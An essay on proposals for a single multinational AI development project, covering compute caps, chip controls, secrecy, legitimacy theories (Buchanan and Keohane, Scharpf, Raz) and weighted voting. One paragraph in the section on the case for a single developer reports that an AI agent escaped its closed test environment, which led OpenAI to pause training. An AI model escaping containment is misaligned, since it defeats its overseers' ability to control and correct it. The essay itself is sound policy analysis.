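# A single global AI project: legitimacy, values and the sharing of benefits

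## What a single global AI project would be

A single global AI project is a proposed institution, controlled jointly by several states, with the sole right to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. Its member states (the signatories of its founding treaty) would ban such development everywhere else on their territory. No such institution exists. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes one as a single secure facility where the world's leading researchers would do all of the most advanced AI work, with the member states supporting it and sharing the results.

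The AGI in the name stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the economically useful thinking work people do. The term has no settled definition. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses a slightly less demanding one in its charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because an AI that can do AI research can help build a better AI researcher, which can then help build an even better one. They call this an intelligence explosion. OpenAI is working towards AI that can do AI research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company believed it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction,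 and that it aimed to have a system that sets its own research questions by March 2028.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims people intend for it. Hausenloy and colleagues do not think anyone knows how to do this for very capable systems. Developers cannot tell what a current model will do by examining its internals, and some of its abilities are discovered only after millions of people have used it. MAGIC is a response to this uncertainty. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that if nobody can predict what a larger model will do, very few people should build larger models, and someone should monitor their work.

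### The four features of MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium, MAGIC, to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Exclusivity separates it from ordinary scientific cooperation, and depends on a cap on the computing power used for training. Signatories would make it illegal for anyone but MAGIC to carry out a training run above a set number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It also sketches a version with two thresholds, in which a developer above the lower one would have to report to national authorities and undergo audits, and the law would forbid training above the higher one by default. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would continue as before.

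Almost all AI companies work with cloud providers, which rent out computing and already track how large their customers' training runs are. The signatories would order these providers to refuse any run over the cap, and would check one another's compliance. They would also control the specialised chips that train large models, because a developer with its own data centre doesn't need a cloud provider. In 2023 most commercial buyers could get these chips, and nobody tracked where they went. Members would keep a directory of the chips. They would also stop exporting the chips, the designs and the manufacturing equipment to any state that stayed outside the treaty or broke it, so the ban would affect countries that had never agreed to it.

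A cap on computing works only while computing power remains a good guide to what a model can do, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge. Better algorithms get the same ability out of less computing. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Some of that fall may come from cheaper chips, which don't affect a cap counted in operations. If better algorithms accounted for all of it, which is the upper bound, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP set in October 2023 would have had to come down to about 3 × 10²² by October 2026 to keep out the same models. MAGIC would keep lowering the cap, but each cut brings more people within reach of breaking it. The researcher Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that fewer than a hundred actors, probably about thirty, could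 gather enough computing to train a frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability). Policing the cap would be much harder if lowering it raised the number of organisations able to break it to several thousand.

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as those that already existed (in 2023, GPT-4), try to build versions it could prove were safe, and then extend them slowly. If the proof failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. The plan depends heavily on models being "provably safe", but developers still have no such proof for any general-purpose model, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for safer designs. Under a strict reading of the rule, MAGIC might not get beyond its starting point for years, though its proposers might well consider that a success.

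The project would be secured like a nuclear weapons site. Its machines would be cut off from the internet, and its researchers would work in separate compartments. Staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", face prison for leaks, and be barred from similar work after leaving. Singapore is one suggested location because it has good relations with both the United States and China. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, as evidence that a large project can be kept secret, since it employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The example is awkward because, although the project was kept secret from the public, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb's design from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, the most important rival, in 1945.

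It would be hard for MAGIC to be both collective and secure. It would begin with a treaty among a few states, perhaps led by the United States and China, and would need an early and credible promise that every other country could join, because a ban with gaps would fail. Yet each new member would bring more people close to the project's secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues propose broad participation in the ban and narrow participation in the most advanced research, and they would vet findings before sharing them even with scientists from signatory countries. Most members would therefore give up the right to build advanced AI and rely on a laboratory they could not fully inspect. In return, they would get greater safety and a share of the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to copy, and later including the profits of general-purpose systems.

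### The case for a single developer

The argument for a monopoly starts from the claim that a developer that holds a model back for more testing falls behind one that does not. Connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computing power make it both harder to control and easier to sell, so Hausenloy and colleagues expect unsafe systems to win wherever developers compete. A recent case partly supports this. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company's view that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI cites the episode in arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals, so it has an interest in making the setback look large. The pause is also weak evidence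 against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible.

A sole developer can decide for itself to stop and restart. When several companies are racing, a pause has to hold at all of them. If five developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of respecting a pause, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Real developers watch each other, so their chances are not independent, and one defection probably makes the next more likely. Being able to stop matters most if an intelligence explosion is possible, because a model might then gain a great deal of ability during training, and an audit of the finished model would come too late. Hausenloy and colleagues want overseers to be able to abort a training run partway through.

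A single project would also give thieves fewer targets. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the model. Ten companies at the frontier have ten sets of files to protect and ten staffs with access to them, while a single facility would have one of each. But that facility would hold everything worth stealing, so a successful break-in there would do more damage. Another drawback, which Hausenloy and colleagues concede, is that several groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one group would. They would accept a small network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would give up part of the gain in security.

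All of this assumes that the ban holds. A secret project would restart the race, and the cautious developer would by then have publicly committed to going slowly. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside political feasibility and the legal detail of enforcement, which are large omissions. Even if the ban held perfectly, the power it would give to whoever ran the project would be a danger.

### Precedents, and the difference between building and regulating

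Governments have considered a monopoly over a dangerous technology before. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous enough to threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. No state could have used a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted disarmament first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version. A country with a lead in AI would face the same dispute over sequence, because other countries would have to accept controls while it still held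 the advantage.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more popular comparison but in some ways a less apt one. Twelve states founded it in 1954 to pool the cost of large accelerators. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, whereas MAGIC would restrict access to its most important results. CERN's members also didn't forbid anyone else to build an accelerator, and its largest machine has no rival because of its price. People who call for a "CERN for AI" today are often not proposing a monopoly. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), for example, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos objects to a handful of private companies controlling access to frontier AI and proposes a publicly funded system for academic researchers that would run alongside the private ones.

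Two of the four international bodies that Ho and colleagues describe illustrate the most important distinction here, between developing AI jointly and regulating it. The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a joint developer, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire cutting-edge AI and spread access to it, especially in countries that could not afford their own. Its members would have to agree on what to do with that AI. Ho and colleagues name the atomic authority of the 1940s as one precedent for it. The Advanced AI Governance Organization would be a regulator. It would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for civilian nuclear power, and the companies it oversaw would keep their models and their profits.

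MAGIC would need some of both, since a ban on outside development requires inspectors to look for hidden training runs. Their task would be easier than a regulator's in one respect, because they would have to establish only that a large run had taken place, not whether the developer had taken enough care. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that joint development could help a regulator, because a share in collectively built AI could give states a reason to accept the rules.

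### How things stand in December 2026

Private companies lead AI development, and no coalition of states runs a frontier project. Recent agreements between governments fall well short even of regulation. On 9 November, a group of governments and several AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, published the next day as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and lists nine companies. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models and faster warnings about serious incidents, and the developers promise mechanisms to shut their models down, including during training. They set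 no common limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The signatories also agree that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is hard to reconcile with handing frontier AI to one institution.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The regulatory tools he proposed to the Security Council the next day included common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Xinhua reported that Mia Mottley,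 the prime minister of Barbados, had a different emphasis at the summit. She wanted all countries to be able to build, test and use AI in whatever way suited them. A single global project would take away their freedom to build the most advanced systems.

OpenAI has gone further than most companies in asking for an international body. In June, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), called in *Built for broad benefit* for an organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow them down. They also rejected a future in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability". The body Altman proposed in July was plainly a rule-setter. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes it as a US-led forum, modelled partly on the IAEA, that would make AI available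 to the nations and companies that followed its standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but credited commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. None of these plans includes a joint developer, but this is weak evidence against having one, because few companies would propose their own abolition.

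Joint development is still a research topic. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a plan for a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the body that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought notes that proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen within that project. It describes most of the series as work in progress, and does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

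MAGIC says little about matters that a government would want settled before signing. Somebody would have to decide when a paused training run may resume, but Hausenloy and colleagues offer no voting rule and don't explain why states outside the treaty should accept the outcome. They write of aligning AI to "human values and goals" without saying whose values those would be when people disagree, or who would choose. The paper promises signatories an equitable distribution of the gains but gives no formula for it. India would receive the same amount as Iceland if shares were equal for every state, but more than three thousand times as much if they were equal for every person.

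## When an institution has the right to rule

A project like MAGIC would order companies to cancel training runs and would cut off the supply of chips to countries that never joined. Political philosophers distinguish the power to do this from the right to do it, which they call legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to make rules and to attach penalties to breaking them or benefits to following them. If an institution is legitimate, the people subject to it have some reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, whatever a particular rule requires. Someone who has agreed to a club's rules, for example, has this kind of reason to follow even a rule he thinks useless. An AI project would constantly rely on such reasons, because it would tell governments to stop training runs that their own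 experts thought were safe.

### Belief, justice, law and power

An institution has perceived legitimacy when the people it governs believe that it has the right to rule. Many Europeans once believed that God had appointed their kings. This belief helped kings stay in power, but few people now think it gave them the right to rule. A sole developer of advanced AI might easily produce this kind of belief, because it would own the most persuasive systems in the world. It would also struggle to govern without such belief. Buchanan and Keohane expect international institutions to thrive only if democratic publics accept them, and inspectors searching for hidden data centres would need help from local officials and engineers.

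Justice is a more demanding standard than legitimacy. When a parliament passes an unfair tax, most people think that citizens should pay it and campaign to change it. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution need not be fully just to have the right to rule. People disagree so deeply about justice that no institution could win common support if full justice were required, and progress towards justice depends on working institutions. On this view, a project that divided its profits somewhat unfairly could still have the right to enforce its ban, but an extremely unjust one could not.

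An act can be legal without being legitimate, or the reverse. South Africa's parliament enacted apartheid lawfully, but most South Africans had no vote in electing that parliament. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 may have been legitimate but illegal. An independent commission concluded that it was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because NATO had run out of diplomatic ways to protect the people of Kosovo.

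Institutions often have power without the right to rule. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives an example of the reverse in *El problema de la autoridad*, the Spanish translation of a 2006 article. The Polish government in exile in London in 1940 was arguably the legitimate government of Poland, although Germany and the Soviet Union controlled the country. A project that controlled every advanced chip in the world would certainly have effective power, but it would still need to justify its right to rule.

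### The argument from state consent

The most obvious argument is that states agreed to the project. Set out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments represent their people and can take on obligations for them.
2. The governments that sign the treaty sign it freely.
3. Anyone who freely accepts an authority gives it the right to rule them, within the terms they accepted.
4. So the project has the right to rule its signatories, within the terms of the treaty.

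International bodies do get their powers this way. Treaties create them, and the purposes and terms of the treaty limit what they may do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority*. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) traces the premise about accepting an authority to a maxim of Roman law that someone who has consented to a thing cannot claim damages for it. The difficulty lies with the states that would have to sign the treaty.

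Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government with no right to rule its own people, such as a dictatorship, has no legitimacy to pass on to anyone else. This is a practical difficulty because China is one of the two leading AI powers, has about a sixth of the world's population and is not a democracy. A ban that left China out would probably fail, but China's signature wouldn't show that Chinese citizens had authorised anything. The signature would still have some value, since other governments could hold the Chinese government to its promise and people in China may be safer as a result. However, an argument based on these benefits no longer rests on consent.

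One could still require every state's consent, as a rule of thumb to stop strong states from exploiting weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that this would give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside an institution than from the same states within it. Their reply works well for a trade body but is less convincing for an institution that is the sole owner of advanced AI, because that institution could be more dangerous to a weak state than any power outside it.

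A poor democracy may have little real choice about joining an international institution. Buchanan and Keohane say that joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) is "hardly voluntary" for a weak state, because staying out is so damaging. They cite research on the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations (1986 to 1994), in which poor countries' alternatives were so bad that their consent was only nominal. MAGIC's chip embargo would put similar pressure on a state that stayed outside, and so might the gentler incentive that Ho and colleagues suggest, a share in jointly built AI.

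Whether an incentive leaves the choice free depends on what happens to those who refuse. Suppose a country gains 10 units of income a year from AI services it buys abroad, and a treaty would raise that gain to 12 if the country signs and cut it to zero if it doesn't. If refusing left the gain unchanged, the country's signature would be good evidence that it liked the terms. Under this treaty, the signature mostly shows that the country wanted to avoid the loss.

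A patient's consent to an operation counts even when the patient has no tolerable alternative. But the surgeon did not cause the illness, whereas the project's own members would be cutting off trade. They might answer that the embargo exists for safety, since an outsider could use imported chips for a secret training run. This is a reasonable defence of an embargo on advanced chips, but a weaker one of withholding translation or medical software. Either way, the defence is based on safety, and the country's signature adds little to it.

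If the project's authority rests on consent, it has none over a state that refuses to sign. Under treaty law, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. An embargo is the milder way to stop such a state's companies, because governments may usually choose whom they trade with. But only a few firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so an embargo by their home countries could leave the state with nowhere else to buy. Bombing a data centre would need a much stronger justification, because the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

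The project would have to argue that it was protecting people from the outsider's AI. Buchanan and Keohane allow arguments of this kind because they don't think a people's right to govern itself is absolute. They say that if an institution is created to restrain a democracy waging an unjust war, the democracy's objection alone could not discredit the institution. In Scharpf's work on economic interdependence, a German central bank decision on interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for it. Foreigners put at risk by a country's dangerous AI can likewise complain that they had no say, but the country's people can make the same complaint about a project that imposes a rule to stop them. The dispute therefore depends on how dangerous the AI really is, which the two sides are likely to disagree about.

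Even a willing democracy consents only to the treaty it signed. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) describes how the European Court of Justice read the treaties far more broadly than the governments that wrote them had intended. Changing the treaties takes unanimous agreement, so one government can protect a reading that nearly all the others dislike. A project with a falling cap on computing would face this problem from the start, because it would have to keep deciding what counted as the most advanced AI. A state that had agreed to ban giant training runs might find the ban extended to university research on algorithms.

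The European Central Bank is similarly independent. National parliaments can overrule a national central bank with an ordinary law, but they can change the European bank's mandate only by changing a treaty. But that mandate is narrow: the bank has to keep prices stable. Anyone can check the inflation rate, while nobody publishes a comparable figure for whether an AI system is safe.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

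Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it, and suggest that those states might reaffirm the treaty from time to time. They add three substantive conditions. First, the institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. Second, it must provide benefits that people could not get without it, and there must be no feasible alternative that is significantly better. Third, its behaviour must match its stated goals and procedures reasonably well. The institution must also give outsiders the information they need to judge whether it meets these conditions, and let them challenge whom it is accountable to and for what.

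They call this the Complex Standard. It does not require a world democracy, which they think is impossible for now because there is no worldwide public used to discussing common decisions and many states are not democratic themselves. An institution's claim to rule is stronger the more of the conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them, with no fixed pass mark.

A single global project could meet some of the conditions for having the right to rule. Banning large training runs doesn't in itself violate anyone's basic rights, and many democracies might sign up. Its supporters could also argue that it offers protection from AI built elsewhere, which no country can secure alone. They would then have the harder task of showing that the project does better than a regulator that inspected several developers.

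The human rights condition is harder to apply when the project withholds something useful. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assuming that an institution must provide something merely because it can. By that reasoning the WTO does no wrong by failing to run hospitals, but it also doesn't forbid anyone else to run them. If the project had the only AI that could design a certain treatment, and had banned everyone else from building one, it would be much harder for it to argue that the treatment was someone else's responsibility.

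Past institutions have often failed to do what they promised. In the 1990s and early 2000s the United Nations ran the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions and spend the money on food and other essentials. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil through it, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government. Buchanan and Keohane also cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund enforced its loan conditions less strictly against countries with powerful allies. An AI project that raided a small country's data centre but overlooked a large training run in the United States would also be enforcing its rules unevenly, with worse consequences.

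Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies like the WTO, which generally don't use force. They deliberately set aside a stronger idea of legitimacy, usually applied to states, which includes the right to use coercion to keep others out of the institution's field. By banning outside development, the project would claim that right. Passing their test would therefore show only that the project deserved about as much support as a good trade organisation, which is a good deal less than it would be asking for.

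### Participation and results

Scharpf uses Abraham Lincoln's phrases to divide democratic legitimacy into two parts, which political scientists call input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, comes from participation, because decisions follow what the governed want. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, comes from results, because decisions solve common problems and the institutions prevent abuse. A country can rely more on one than on the other, but Scharpf doesn't think a good record on one can fully make up for a bad record on the other.

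He also holds that a government needs more justification as the interests it may override become more important. He thinks this explains why few people worried about the European Community's legitimacy in its early decades, when most of its decisions did not seriously hurt anything voters cared about. An AI project, by contrast, would affect national defence, economic growth and jobs from its first day, and European governments have insisted on keeping a veto over these matters.

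The project has a promising case for legitimacy based on results, since few results could be as valuable as preventing a catastrophe. But people would have trouble seeing that success. If the project worked, there would be no catastrophe, and some would conclude that there wouldn't have been one anyway. The drawbacks would be easier to see, for instance when the project delayed a model that might have found new medicines. As of December 2026, there are also no results to judge it by.

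The project does badly on participation. If every member has a veto, it may be unable to act when members disagree. If a majority decides, the losing states need some reason to accept the outcome. Scharpf thinks this takes a shared identity, a sense among the losers that the majority cares what happens to them. Citizens of one country often have that sense about each other, but Americans and Chinese mostly don't, and no voting formula would create it. The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal have made a related complaint that the whole debate on AI governance focuses too much on getting good outcomes and too little on who makes the decisions and by what procedure.

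Good procedure might still give an AI project some legitimacy. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds a third kind of legitimacy to Scharpf's two, which depends on how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation an institution is in running its own affairs. An AI project could hold hearings and publish its reasons without waiting for a world public to form, though its secrecy would limit both.

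### Authority as a service

Raz thinks an authority is justified when it serves the people under it by helping them do what they already have good reason to do. Consent plays only a small part in his view. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out three conditions. People must follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying the authority than by using their own judgement. Getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. And the authority must base its orders on its subjects' reasons, not its own interests.

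The theory seems to apply well to limits on dangerous training runs. Every government has a strong reason not to let an AI system kill its citizens, but a government in a race may misjudge the danger, or see it clearly and continue because its rivals would. An authority that can stop everybody at once helps each government act on a reason it already had. On this view, a government could be under the project's authority even without having signed. That conclusion favors the project, and many people will see it as a reason to doubt the theory.

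It can be hard to judge whether a government does better by obeying the project. Suppose there are 100 proposed training runs, of which 10 are dangerous. A government deciding for itself would let 3 dangerous runs through and wrongly block 10 safe ones. The project would let only 1 dangerous run through but wrongly block 30 safe ones. Obeying the project therefore prevents 2 more dangerous runs and loses 20 more safe ones, so it is better only if a dangerous run does more than ten times as much harm as a lost safe run would have done good. That will seem obvious to someone who fears extinction, but perhaps not to a finance minister in a poor country who thinks the dangers are exaggerated and badly wants the growth.

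Raz's conditions also have to be met separately for each subject. He thinks political authorities probably have less authority than they claim. The project might well have the right to limit training runs but no right to control how an AI tutor teaches history in Indonesian schools, since a people has good reason to decide that for itself. The philosopher Antoinette Scherz asks whether sovereignty exempts certain issues from international authority in this way, and what counts as a reason for a state. The project would also lose its authority, by Raz's test, if it kept the ban in place to protect its own income.

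Several philosophers think Raz's whole approach gets authority wrong. The title of Himma's paper states the objection: *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind". If a friend manages money better than I do, I would be wise to take her advice, but her skill doesn't give her a right to order me to follow it. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's test also fails to identify when a democracy has authority over its citizens.

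These objections are more pressing for advanced AI than for the human officials Raz had in mind. A superintelligence might judge almost everything better than any government could. If better judgement were enough, the people who controlled it could claim authority over nearly every part of life. Only the condition about matters that people should decide for themselves would limit that claim, and Raz doesn't list those matters. He was not trying to justify global rule, and in *The Future of State Sovereignty* (2017) he holds that people who want progress towards world government overlook its evils.

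### Comparison with a private company

Some supporters of an international project claim only that it would face fewer legitimacy problems than a private company, especially if its members were democratically accountable and represented every region of the world. A company that builds very powerful AI makes decisions that could affect all of humanity, but it answers mainly to its shareholders.

The claim is plausible, since nobody elected the leaders of OpenAI or Google. But a project could easily be representative without being accountable, or the reverse. If China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam joined, it would represent more of the world, but its members would be less accountable to voters. A group of rich democracies would be more accountable to its own citizens, but Buchanan and Keohane point out that such governments tend to neglect everyone else's interests. The World Bank has long been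 accountable mainly to its largest donors.

Even if every member of the project were a democracy, each voter would have little influence over it. Voters elect a parliament, which supports a government, which appoints a delegate to a board, which appoints a director, who approves a training run. Buchanan and Keohane argue that popular control becomes nominal somewhere along a chain like this, and that global institutions make the chain longer.

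The comparison also leaves out how much power each claims. A company has no right to ban its competitors, its customers can go elsewhere, and a court can order it to stop. The project would ban all competition, and there might be no higher court with power over it. This would be one of the largest expansions of an international organisation's power ever attempted. So the project could have a much better claim to rule than OpenAI and still not have a strong enough claim to justify its ban. The comparison favours the project most clearly if a company is about to gain that much power anyway, without asking for any right to it.

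### Secrecy against accountability

According to Buchanan and Keohane, to hold an institution to account the public needs standards to judge it by, information about what it does, and some way to punish failure. A secure AI project would withhold much of that information. There are good reasons for MAGIC's strict secrecy, since it protects the models from theft, and publishing a training method could help a developer break the ban.

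Buchanan and Keohane treat persistent secrecy as evidence against an institution. They compare such an institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, which gives the buyer reason to suspect a bad one. Secrecy would be weaker evidence against a global AI project, which would have an innocent reason to withhold information that could help thieves. But an official could give the same reason for hiding a failed safety test, and outsiders would have no way to tell whether it was the real one.

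Raz raises a similar difficulty when he writes, in a passage that Kirby quotes, that "to exist authorities must be knowable". People can't rely on an authority to guide them unless a reasonable inquiry could show them that it deserves to. Placani (2021) doubts that this requirement can be met even for authorities in general, and a laboratory cut off from the internet would make it harder to meet.

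The monopoly would also weaken outside scrutiny, for reasons that have little to do with physical security. Buchanan and Keohane rely heavily on outside experts, journalists and campaigners who each know a little about an institution. Its officials can't tell when somebody will combine what these people know, so they have a reason to behave. With frontier AI, the people best able to do this are employed at rival laboratories. The project would have hired some of them and closed down the laboratories where the rest worked, and it would bar its own former staff from similar work.

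The project could publish its budget, its members' votes, its rules for stopping and restarting a run, and a list of serious incidents, while keeping its models, methods and security arrangements secret. Inspectors with security clearances could check the rest, as committees of the US Congress do with the intelligence agencies. In arms control, engineers have designed equipment that confirms that a warhead has certain properties without revealing the warhead's design. Similar methods might confirm that a training run had stayed within a limit on computing.

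This would help, but it wouldn't fully satisfy Buchanan and Keohane. They want information to reach both the inspectors and people who may dispute who the inspectors should be. Their presumption in favour of openness is strong but not absolute, and they accept that openness can do harm, for example by encouraging negotiators to take extreme positions in public. A project could reasonably refuse to publish a model, but it would have a much weaker excuse for hiding who had asked to use one and for what purpose.

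### The emergency defence

Some would argue that an institution may rule without full consent when nothing else would avert a disaster, just as a man doesn't have to wait for permission to break down his neighbour's door and put out a fire. On this view, a single AI project may rule without full consent because uncontrolled AI development could cause a catastrophe that only such a project can prevent.

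Buchanan and Keohane say that people might reasonably accept an institution that failed one or two of their conditions for legitimacy if there was no feasible alternative and life without the institution would be grim enough. They also require some reason to believe that the institution has the resources and the political will to correct its failings. A project that used the emergency to excuse its faults and did nothing to correct them would not qualify.

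The usual reply is that emergencies justify only limited and temporary powers. The Roman republic appointed a dictator for a particular task and no more than about six months. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, lets governments suspend some rights in a public emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it never permits torture or slavery.

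If the danger comes from unsafe systems, the situation requires a ban on dangerous training runs and enough inspection to enforce it. It does not obviously require the project to build advanced AI itself, keep the profits, or choose the values its systems follow, and preventing the danger would not give the project a right to do these things. Supporters could answer that some developers will evade the ban as algorithms improve, so somebody has to build safe AI first as a defence. That may be right, but they would then have to show that the project could build it safely, which nobody yet knows how to do.

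Keeping the powers temporary is harder still. People won't forget how to train large models, so the project could truthfully say every year that the danger remained. Egypt's government declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Sadat in 1981 and kept it in force until 2012. A fixed end date would help only if the project couldn't ignore it.

The euro crisis is a milder example of how emergency rule undermines consent. Scharpf (2012) argued that the crisis was destroying the ability of democratic member states to lend their own legitimacy to European rule. In a July 2015 referendum, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms. About a week later, the Greek government accepted terms that were no easier, because the likely alternative was to leave the euro. The rescue may have been better for Greece than leaving, but it would be odd to say that Greek voters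 had authorised it.

Someone also has to decide when an emergency begins and ends. The project's staff would know the most about the danger, but they would lose their emergency powers if they declared the danger over. In Rome, one of the consuls named the dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. An AI project would need an outside body to grant and revoke its emergency powers, and the project's members would have to agree on who sat on that body.

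## Who gets a vote, and how much it weighs

The project's members would also need a rule for counting votes. The simplest gives each state one vote, as in the UN General Assembly. This makes it harder for large states to ignore small ones, but it gives people very unequal influence. Iceland's vote counts as much as India's, and states with about 8 per cent of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority.

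Weighting votes by population would treat people as equals. If every country joined, India and China would together have about 35 per cent of the votes and the United States about 4 per cent. But governments would cast these votes, so the system would be less democratic than it looks. China's government would control about a sixth of the votes on behalf of people who cannot vote it out of office. An elected government would also cast all its country's votes the same way, including those of citizens who had voted against it.

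A third method gives votes in proportion to how much each member invests or how much it uses the service. Shareholders vote this way in most companies, and members of the International Monetary Fund roughly do too. The rationale is that those who pay for something or depend on it most should have the most say. That seems reasonable for a telephone network, since a country that makes few international calls has little at stake in how the network runs. It is less reasonable for advanced AI, which could ruin a country's main export industry even if the country had neither paid for it nor used it.

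Some institutions combine these ideas. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Each extra condition protects another group but makes decisions harder to reach.

### Voting share and voting power

A member with 40 per cent of the votes doesn't necessarily have 40 per cent of the power. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures power by how often a member's vote changes the result. The calculation considers every group of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a group if the proposal would fail without that member's vote. A member's index is the number of groups in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

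Suppose that three members, A, B and C, share 100 votes.

| Votes of A, B and C | Votes needed | Groups that can pass a proposal | Power of A, B and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48, 30, 22 | more than half | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 52, 28, 20 | more than half | A, AB, AC, ABC | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 52, 28, 20 | at least two-thirds | AB, AC, ABC | 60%, 20%, 20% |

With 48 votes, A has no more power than C, which has 22, because any two members can outvote the third. Four more votes would give A all the power. B and C would still hold 48 votes between them, but they couldn't change any result. Raising the threshold to two-thirds would give them some power back. A would then be decisive in all three winning groups, and B and C in one each, so A would have three-fifths of the power.

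From 1958 until the European Economic Community enlarged in 1973, Luxembourg had a vote but no power in decisions made by qualified majority. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, or about 6 per cent of the total. A qualified majority took 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the countries in favour had exactly 11 votes without it. That could never happen, because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes.

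The index treats every possible group of members as equally likely, which is unrealistic because allies usually vote together and enemies usually don't. It measures the power that the rules give a member, regardless of its alliances.

### Intelsat's rules

Intelsat, the satellite body mentioned earlier, is the main model for a project with weighted votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how its founders set votes by each country's expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. Such a rule can favour whoever decides what counts as use, even if it sounds neutral. Intelsat's founders also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Guam.

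Forethought puts the initial American share of the votes at 60.1 per cent and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5 per cent, but these figures are inconsistent. The founding treaty let new members have up to 17 per cent of the votes and cut existing members' votes in proportion to make room. A share of 60.1 per cent could therefore have fallen to 49.9 per cent (60.1 × 0.83), and the United States would have lost its majority.

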